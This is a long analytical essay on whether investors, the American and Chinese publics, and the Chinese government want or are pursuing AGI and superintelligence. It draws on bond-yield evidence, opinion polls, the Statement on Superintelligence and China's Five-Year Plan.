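In their published forecasts, large fund managers are optimistic about AI, but much less so than its developers. Vanguard (2026), one of the largest managers of index funds, expects the American economy to grow by 3% in 2027. It calls this noticeably higher than other professional forecasts and the start of an "economic sea change". But it compares AI with the personal computer, and says investors may have to wait another year or two to learn whether AI will matter as much.

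Economists gave similar answers in 2023, when the Centre for Macroeconomics asked a European panel how AI would affect global growth over the next decade. Of those who answered, 64% chose "increase (to 4-6%)" and 36% chose "remain unchanged". Many of the 64% commented that they expected a smaller increase than that. Even 4-6% is far below the 30% a year that some forecasters associate with AGI, though economists aren't investors and the survey is three years old.

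A useful survey of fund managers or shareholders would ask how likely they think AGI is, by what date, and whether they would still hold their shares if it never came. Asking only whether AI shares are overpriced would not show who expects AGI, because investors who think so may still expect it, while others may think the shares are cheap and expect only better software.

Wachter and Wachter try to infer expectations from spending instead. They reason that the five technology firms must expect a boom, because they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their capital expenditure. In their model, the spending planned through 2027 fits a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. They also assume a 50% chance of another such boom in each of two later years.

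Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* recommends treating the most extreme outcomes as unlikely. In one of its milder outcomes, the AI sector grows from roughly 3% to 8% of the American economy by 2030. The 50% is an assumption, not a figure derived from the firms' spending. Managers might also overspend because they fear falling behind a rival, so the spending is better evidence of hopes for a large AI industry than of a belief in superintelligence.

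### The test from interest rates

It is hard to tell from share prices whether investors expect AGI, because superintelligence could make shares far more valuable or kill everyone. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed looking at long-term interest rates, which they argue would rise in both cases. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.

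Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today and may prefer to borrow, while someone who expects everyone to be dead by then has no reason to save. If enough people expect one or the other, savings become scarce and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. The relevant measure is the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation.

Economists often write the relationship as

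r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person. The symbol ρ stands for impatience, the preference for having things sooner, and a risk of extinction has the same effect as more impatience. The symbol θ stands for how strongly people dislike uneven consumption over time. If θ is 1, people who consume twice as much get half as much benefit from an extra dollar.

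*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow et al., 2023) gives an example with ρ at 1% and θ at 1. If growth is 1% a year, the real rate is 1% + 1 × 1% = 2%, close to the usual rate in rich countries. If growth is 30% a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, the real rate is 1% + 1 × 30% = 31%.

Few investors would be certain whether explosive growth will happen. A bond that pays $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, is worth about $82 today at a real interest rate of 2%, but only about $7 at 31%. An investor who gives explosive growth a 10% chance would pay the weighted average, 0.9 × $82.03 + 0.1 × $6.72, or $74.50, and earn about 3.0% a year after inflation.

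| Chance that growth is 30% a year for the whole decade | Price today of $100 in ten years | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $82.03 | 2.0% |
| 10% | $74.50 | 3.0% |
| 25% | $63.20 | 4.7% |
| 50% | $44.38 | 8.5% |
| 100% | $6.72 | 31.0% |

The real yield on ten-year American government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). On the table's assumptions, this would fit a chance of about 9%. That estimate depends heavily on what the yield would be without AI. If it were 1% instead of 2%, the chance would double to about 18%, and if it were still 2.91%, the chance would be zero. Large government debts and central bank policy may also raise real yields.

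The table shows that yields would have to be much higher if most investors thought explosive growth was imminent. But a real yield of around 3% is compatible with a fairly substantial chance of such growth, though one below 50%, especially if it would start late in the decade or after the bond has paid out.

Halperin draws a similar distinction in a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but within historical norms. Halperin concluded that investors weren't predicting 30% growth with any strong confidence, and called the test a "simple gut check". He said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%.

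Chow and colleagues offer two explanations for low interest rates. Investors may be right that AGI is decades away, or they may be badly underestimating how soon it will arrive. The second is possible partly because people who disagree with the market have trouble profiting from their view. A bet against long-term bonds can lose money for years before it pays off, and it never pays off if AI kills everyone.

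### Why rates might stay low anyway

The formula has some support. Using inflation-linked bonds and long-term forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that real rates tend to be higher where people expect more growth. They also acknowledge exceptions. For example, AI might create goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that reverses ageing. An extra dollar could then be just as valuable to a much richer person, so people would still want to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who think they might lose their jobs to AI may also save more as a precaution.

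The bond market's response to new AI models is a more direct challenge. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

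The study used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 of the 30 releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases when the forecast moved closer.

The result is suggestive but not conclusive. Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with thousands of random sets of dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days on either side of all 30 releases, a fall this large was unlikely to be chance, even after they adjusted for testing many kinds of bond. Over 30 trading days on either side, the fall no longer passed that stricter test. More than half the releases were in 2025, so many of the periods overlap.

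If the simple theory is right, falling yields mean that each release made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to roughly 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's annual growth. Andrews and Farboodi find their estimates surprisingly large and consider several other explanations.

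One explanation is that the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If the people who buy safe bonds lose wages to AI and own few shares, they become poorer and more cautious even while the economy grows quickly. A related explanation is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of what they gain.

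Another possible explanation is that faster growth would bring in more taxes and make government debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against an American default, which hardly moved around most AI model releases.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, reports that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight ones. This would fit the share-ownership explanation, since models that anyone can download probably spread the gains more widely. It could also reflect other differences between the companies that release each kind.

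The natural rate is the real interest rate that economists expect once temporary shocks have passed. By many estimates it has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020, and some economists attribute the rise to expectations about AI. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around major model releases. AI news therefore doesn't seem to explain the rise, at least up to the end of 2025. Chinn (2026) shows in *Is It Real?* that real yields rose again in 2026, but doesn't identify the cause. Borrowing to build data centres may be part of it, and that would raise rates even if no lender expected AGI.

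At least one large investor, PIMCO, has taken the new evidence seriously. Its *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* suggests that AI could be good for bonds over the medium term because people will save more as a precaution. If that is right, low real rates are weaker evidence that investors don't expect AGI than Chow and colleagues supposed. The studies of model releases show that investors react to AI news, but they would also react if they expected only a large change in who earns what.

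### Savers who never chose the aim

Many people who finance AI companies have no opinion about superintelligence. A teacher whose pension is in an index fund, for example, may be invested in AI companies because the fund buys shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to each company's value. Nobody at the fund has to decide whether superintelligence is likely or desirable.

She was already helping to finance it before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Her fund would have owned a little of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which spent some of their profits on data centres and stakes in Anthropic, as Axios reported in 2025. When an index adds Anthropic, the funds that follow it have to buy Anthropic's shares. If Anthropic made up 1% of her fund and she had saved $50,000 there, she would own $500 worth.

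Most of that $500 would go to whoever sold the shares, which would be Anthropic only if the fund bought them directly from the company. The purchase still helps Anthropic a little, because steady demand supports the share price, and a higher price lets the company raise more from each new share. In investment data, she looks the same as someone who bought the shares hoping for superintelligence.

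She could switch to another fund if her pension scheme offers one, but she has almost no way to change what the company does. The fund manager normally votes on behalf of its savers. Anthropic's founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could outvote every fund that owned Anthropic, even if all of them voted against building powerful AI. A separate trust generally chooses the majority of the board.

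## What the public wants

In a detailed American survey from autumn 2025, 5% of adults wanted developers to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, while 30% thought nobody should ever build it. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, carried out the survey for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Most other polls cover AI in general, so they are weaker evidence of whether people want superintelligence.

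### What Americans say about superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October. The firm weighted the answers to match the national population, and the margin of error is 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" can pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

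| When developers should build it | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the firm classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

Some of these figures come from subtracting one published number from another. The columns add up to about 96%, and the remaining respondents were presumably unsure.

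The Future of Life Institute's summary of its own survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), emphasises that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure excludes the roughly 11% who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. Together the two groups make up about 16% of adults, a quarter as many as the 64% who would forbid superhuman AI for now or for good.

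More than half of that 64% would accept superhuman AI if it were proven safe. So the survey is much stronger evidence that Americans don't want companies to build it under present conditions than that they never want it built.

The description may have made people more cautious. It included critics' warnings of "extreme risks" and the fact that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. But it also mentioned "enormous benefits", and two-thirds of respondents thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. About as many thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

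Opposition was strongest among people who did well on a quiz about what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 72% wanted to wait for proof of safety or never build superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the score partly measures exposure to warnings about AI, because the quiz asked, among other things, whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people who follow the warnings would know those answers. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that opposition doesn't come from ignorance. Supporters were more likely to describe themselves as advanced or expert.

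Many people expect superhuman AI but don't want it. In the same survey, 67% thought developers would build it and 23% thought something would prevent it. At least 31% of adults must therefore expect it while wanting developers to wait or never build it. Like the researchers who call AGI inevitable, they could sincerely say that it is coming whatever anyone does, but that would not make them supporters.

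Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again in a September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The first survey let people make their support depend on proof of safety, while the second asked whether they opposed companies building it, so the fall from 64% to 58% doesn't show that opposition has weakened.

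An older poll had similar results. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies opinion on AI regulation, asked voters whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% agreed, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. Chatbots were new then, so the result is mainly useful as evidence that opposition predates the latest models.

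Each of these three polls comes from an organisation with a position on AI policy or from a firm that has worked for one. FLI has encouraged independent researchers to run more studies of this kind.

### Polls about AI in general

Pollsters who aren't campaigning on AI have asked many more questions about its pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll drew its sample from a randomly recruited panel, so its results depend less on who volunteers for online surveys. The polling firm YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 citizens a similar question for The Economist, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a third poll. Blue Rose Research (2026) found somewhat less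 concern in an online survey of 6,594 people.

| Poll | When (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Blue Rose Research | March | 57% | 26% | 2% |
| YouGov | July | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Very few people in the first three polls think AI is moving too slowly, and only 8% do in the fourth. The difference may be due to the answer options. Pew recorded 16% as not sure and Blue Rose 15%, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so people in its poll with no firm view may have picked one of those three answers.

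These results don't measure opposition to superintelligence. A nurse may think AI is moving too fast because her hospital's new scheduling program doesn't work, yet have no opinion about superintelligence. Someone else may be happy with the pace of today's chatbots but want companies to stop well before superintelligence.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, asked what American companies should do about powerful AI systems. Given four options, 47% of respondents chose to slow development and 30% chose to stop it until the systems' safety can be evaluated. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

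Few Americans reject AI altogether. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it.

### How wording changes the answers

In FLI's survey, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Less than half that share chose to stop in the Quinnipiac poll, even though it came a year later and after prominent warnings about AI agents. FLI's respondents rated the pause on its own, while Quinnipiac's could choose the milder option of slowing down. Many people who agree to a pause probably want some restraint on AI development but don't have a strong view about how much.

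People can also support conflicting policies when they rate proposals one at a time. Among respondents to FLI's survey who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach with the same group, so more than half supported each approach and at least a few must have supported both.

Offering a middle option makes a similar difference. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about society instead and let people answer that the harm and good are equal. In that survey, 39% chose more harm, 9% chose more good, and slightly over half chose the middle option.

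Polls about optimism are also hard to compare, because a person can be optimistic that AI will improve but pessimistic about its effects on society. Blue Rose Research found that 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic, although 57% of the same sample thought it was moving too fast. Two months later, a YouGov poll asked about AI's effects on society and found 25% optimistic and 51% pessimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

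In that May poll, 71% said AI was moving too fast, eight points more than in YouGov's July poll. If the two samples were of similar size, the gap is a little too large for chance alone to explain. Opinion may have shifted, or the question may have changed. Small movements between single polls are weak evidence that opinion has changed.

A poll that asked people whether they wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), without explaining the term, would also be hard to interpret. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and animals, asked Americans when several kinds of AI would arrive but didn't define them. Its *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports a typical answer of two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, though many researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing. Respondents may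 have taken "general" to mean a chatbot that can discuss any topic.

A poll's sponsor matters mostly through its choice of questions. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards won every pairing they appeared in. It also found that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is easy to support because it seems to have no downside. But Quinnipiac, which has no campaign on AI, also found 86% in favour of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Although a sponsor's interest is a good reason to read the question carefully, it doesn't justify dismissing the answer when a neutral pollster gets a similar one.

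### What changes when a poll mentions China

The argument that everyone else is building superintelligence usually refers to a rival country, and many Americans care about staying ahead. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults how important it is for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. Of these, 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% compared with 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

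National competition looks less important when people compare it with other goals. In the AP-NORC poll, around eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

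In FLI's survey, 59% of adults thought that competing with other countries was a good reason to build superhuman AI, but only 16% wanted development to continue through normal business or as fast as possible. At least 43% therefore thought competition was a good reason to build it but didn't want development to continue in either of those ways.

Pew's question doesn't mention superintelligence either. Someone who wants American leadership in AI may be thinking of better medical software or cheaper drones. She could also believe that nobody should build superintelligence.

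Some survey questions about China are ambiguous. In early 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect AI would have on "U.S. competition with China" over ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It found that 43% expected a negative effect, 5% expected a positive one, and 30% were not sure. Those who expected a negative effect may have thought that China would win or that the competition would become more dangerous.

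None of these comparisons isolates the effect of mentioning China, because the polls also differ in other ways. A better test would be to split one sample at random, ask one half whether companies should build superintelligence, and ask the other half the same question after a sentence about China's progress. If support were 16% in the first half and 25% in the second, for example, the race argument would have persuaded some people, but most would still not want companies to build it.

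### Surveys in China

Chinese surveys show more support for advanced AI. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) analysed 1,032 responses collected between May and July 2021. It defined "strong AI" as including both human-level AI and superintelligence. Of the participants, 77% said that people should develop strong AI, and 68% said that it would pose an existential risk to humanity. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% must have held both views.

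This sample is far from representative of China's population. The researchers shared the questionnaire through contacts on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and anyone interested could fill it in. About 29% of participants were AI scholars or worked in AI development, and another 27% came from other natural sciences. Support was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and superintelligence seemed more distant to most people then.

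Much of the gap between China's 77% and America's 16% could come from differences between the survey questions. Zeng and Sun asked whether people should develop strong AI, while FLI's respondents could say that they wanted it only once it was safe. Many who chose that option might have said yes to the Chinese question. If all of them were counted as supporters, along with everyone whose answer was ambiguous, American support would be 66%. That assumption is generous, but it shows that the same opinions can appear as broad support or broad opposition depending on the question.

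Two surveys of younger Chinese people cover AI more generally. Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* reports overwhelmingly positive attitudes to generative AI and a strong interest in making money from it. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* found that students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction. Yet 85% wanted the government to regulate it, and only 6% did not.

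China also has public critics of superintelligence. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", Zeng Yi, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, argues for putting safety first. One expert's interview doesn't show how many people agree, but its publication in a state newspaper suggests that caution about superintelligence is an acceptable position in China.

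None of this evidence represents opinion in India or Europe, where more than two billion people live. Even perfect polls of the United States and China would cover only about a fifth of humanity. To learn what "everyone" wants, pollsters would have to ask the same question, with the same definition and answer options, in many more countries.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the month it released its survey, the Future of Life Institute also published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence public appeal for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

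The statement's introduction welcomes innovative AI tools that "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", so people can sign it and keep using chatbots without contradicting themselves. The ban it proposes could also be lifted one day, which puts it closer to the view of the 34% in FLI's survey who would wait for proof of safety than to that of the 30% who answered "never".

The first signatories included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Prince Harry also signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and public figures from the left and right, and calls them the broadest group ever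 to sign an open letter on AI safety.

These names refute the literal claim that everyone wants superintelligence. They also show that opposition isn't confined to one party or to people who know little about AI. But the number of signatures is nearly useless as a measure of public opinion.

The number of signatures on the statement began at just over 2,000, had passed 50,000 by the time of the newsletter, and later reached 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. A more recent count on the Future of Life Institute's website is 134,015. This growth could equally reflect changing minds or publicity, since people can sign only if they have heard of the statement. Supporters of superintelligence have no way to register their view, so the count can never fall or show that they are the majority.

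If FLI's survey is right, 64% of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States, or about 170 million people, oppose building superhuman AI for now. Even if all 134,015 signatories were American adults, fewer than one in a thousand of those opponents would have signed the statement. The number of signatures is therefore not good evidence that the statement is a fringe cause or that the public demands what it calls for.

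### Whether people vote with their use

A common objection to all these polls is that people's behaviour contradicts them. More than a billion people use chatbots, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Economists often trust such choices more than stated opinions, because people give up time and sometimes money to use a product but almost nothing to answer a poll.

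The objection has some force, because opinions about a technology that doesn't exist yet can be shallow. Lakshya Jain, director of political data at the American magazine The Argument, thinks the dangers of AI stay theoretical for voters until they notice its effects in their own lives. Some of the people who told FLI's pollsters that nobody should ever build superhuman AI had probably never thought about it before.

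Using a chatbot shows only that someone prefers it to the available alternatives. A man who asks one to plan a holiday has shown that he prefers it to a guidebook, but nobody has offered him a choice between a world with superintelligence and a world without it. If he stopped using the chatbot, its developer would lose one user in a billion and carry on as before, whereas a law could stop every developer from building superintelligence. He can reasonably use the chatbot and vote for the law, just as someone who drives at the current speed limit can vote for a lower one.

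In FLI's own survey, 46% of adults used AI tools at least once a week, but only 16% wanted development of superhuman AI to continue through normal business or as quickly as possible. Even if everyone in that 16% were a weekly user, they would make up only 35% of weekly users. So at least about two-thirds of weekly users did not support building superhuman AI on those terms.

People who use AI are still more favourable towards it than people who don't. Of those who supported continued development of superhuman AI, 42% used AI tools daily, while 27% of those who opposed it had never used any. Annenberg's June and July survey found a similar pattern. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to have a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one. Among non-users, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Familiarity may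 reduce people's fears, or people who like AI may use it more.

In the same survey, most heavy users wanted more regulation even though they liked AI. 63% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users, and just 6% of heavy users thought the government had done too much.

Americans have become more wary of AI even as more of them use it, which suggests that using AI does not mean approving of it. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic had risen from 37% to 51% in about a year, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44% to 55%. Only 21% said they could trust what AI told them most or almost all of the time. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024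 to 47% in 2026.

Some people have little choice about using AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 27% had used it for school or work projects, and a manager or teacher presumably expected some of them to.

Customers keep moving to more capable models, but this doesn't show that they want superintelligence. A programmer who switches to a tool that makes fewer mistakes probably wants AI to keep improving, though not necessarily without limit. A system that exceeds the best humans at nearly everything could bring dangers that a better coding tool doesn't, including the loss of her job. Even if she used superintelligence, that wouldn't show that she had wanted it built, because she might well use it to keep up with colleagues who did.

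People who use chatbots help companies that want to build AGI, because their use brings in money for research. They can contribute without sharing that aim, as can savers whose pension funds own AI shares, although chatbot users can stop more easily.

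## Whether China, the United States and other governments are pursuing AGI

When Americans say that somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't, they usually mean China. The Chinese government has no publicly known central project to build AGI, and its main plans for AI are about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use it. But at least four leading Chinese AI companies say they want AGI, and the state funds research institutes that say the same. Claims about what "China" wants often lump together the government, the companies and the scientists, who have different aims and means.

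### Why some experts think China is not racing

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, say that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI as a step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. They say it is unclear whether the top leaders even want AGI. They believe that the race is between American companies, and that these companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

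The Chinese government's main AI policy, AI+ (人工智能+), aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. In its 2025 opinion on the policy, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which is somewhat broader than the Chinese text. China could meet both targets with AI no more capable than today's.

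China's 15th Five-Year Plan guides policy from 2026 to 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). The plan has only one clause on AGI, which takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI.

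The Plan's most forceful language is about other technologies. It calls for "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in fields such as integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software, but calls only for researchers to "explore" ways to develop AGI.

China's policy on imported chips also doesn't look like a sprint to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after the United States relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. If Beijing believed the first country to reach AGI would win everything, it would probably have bought every chip it could get. But even with that belief, it might have limited imports if it expected a long race, in which a strong domestic chip industry would matter more than a year or two of extra computing power.

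ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, staged a debate in early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI. The Skeptic's best evidence was a funding round in which China's industry ministry named AGI as a focus. The projects it described aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips, and the ministry put AGI in the same group as the metaverse. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy, but warned that this could change.

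### One Chinese term with two translations

Part of the dispute is about how to translate the term 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "general-purpose". A translator can therefore choose "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a machine that matches people, or "general-purpose AI", which could describe a chatbot already on sale. Other terms in the debate are similarly ambiguous.

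| Chinese term | Possible translations | What depends on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | "Artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI" | Whether the state has named AGI as something to pursue |
| 通用大模型 | "General-purpose large models" | Little, since the term describes models that already exist |
| 自主可控 | "Autonomously controllable" or "self-reliant and controllable" | Whether the phrase seems to describe an independent machine or independence from foreign suppliers |
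| 智能爆发 | "Intelligence explosion" or "intelligence burst" | Whether a warning concerns runaway self-improvement or just rapid progress |

China's top leaders first used the term 通用人工智能 in spring 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading decision-making body, stressed the importance of developing it. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so they may have been thinking of chatbots. According to ChinaTalk, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily a couple of months later referred to the meeting and explained the difference between specialised AI and AI that can do many tasks. Party media often explain major announcements, so the article is fairly good evidence that the leaders meant general-purpose AI.

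The wording of the 2026 Plan is harder to interpret. The key phrase is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives in English as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks 通用人工智能 can no longer safely be read as "general-purpose AI", because the Plan's next sentence treats general-purpose models separately and calls them 通用大模型. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, still translates the term as "general-purpose AI". She thinks it refers to the range of uses a system has, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence.

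Qian has the better argument, though it isn't decisive. Officials would be unlikely to ask researchers to explore a path to products that companies already sell, so the term probably means something beyond today's models. But it could still mean a very versatile tool that falls well short of a human expert. The Plan also calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" in a list of projects in brain science, which sounds more like AGI. The list's separate entry for AI covers chips, software, model design and research on key algorithms, and doesn't mention AGI.

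Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Even if "AGI" is the right translation, a plan to "explore" it doesn't commit the government to a deadline, a budget or a race with anyone.

### Wuhan and the state's AGI research

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the most detailed case that China is pursuing AGI. It describes AGI as a national goal and the inland city of Wuhan as the place where state-backed institutes are testing a way to reach it.

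The work in Wuhan began as two projects. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for 通用人工智能 that would bring AI into the city's industry and science. In 2022 a group led by Peking University set up a second institute to build a "large-scale social simulator". The simulator uses data on individuals, groups and public services to create a virtual society of software agents that can represent millions of people. Officials could use it to explore the possible effects of a policy or get early warning of unrest.

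The simulator is also meant to make AI more capable. Most large language models learn mainly from a fixed collection of text, but the Wuhan researchers want AI to learn by acting in a realistic environment and seeing what happens. As the city uses AI for more tasks, the AI would have more to learn from and could then take on more tasks. Hannas and colleagues expect the government to extend the system to other cities if it succeeds.

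Their evidence about the institutes' aims is strong, but their evidence for a national goal is weaker. They translate 通用人工智能 as AGI throughout, including in the first project's plan for "autonomously controllable AGI". That phrase could also mean "self-reliant general-purpose AI", which would suit a project whose immediate job was to supply AI to local companies.

Better evidence of central support comes from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research. Hannas and colleagues quote its 2025 guide for AGI research, which covers simulated environments and human-like learning. So the Chinese state funds research under the name AGI, although science foundations fund many ideas that may never work.

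Wuhan has much less computing power than the leading American developers. The city's AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used to train AI, so if the centre measures its capacity the same way, it had the equivalent of about 400 H100s. All of Wuhan's computing centres together were due to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s. That is less than 2% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of that year. The researchers hope to need less computing power because their approach relies on "small data, big tasks", but they haven't shown that it can produce AGI.

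The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is a better-known state-backed effort. Zhu Songchun founded it in 2020 after returning from a career in the United States. According to the institute's brochure, it set up a national key laboratory for general artificial intelligence (通用人工智能) with Peking University in 2023, and began a training programme in the field with the education ministry's support. In 2024 it unveiled Tong Tong, an AI in the form of a little girl, which it called the world's first "general intelligent person". The Beijing city government mentioned Tong Tong in its work report for that year.

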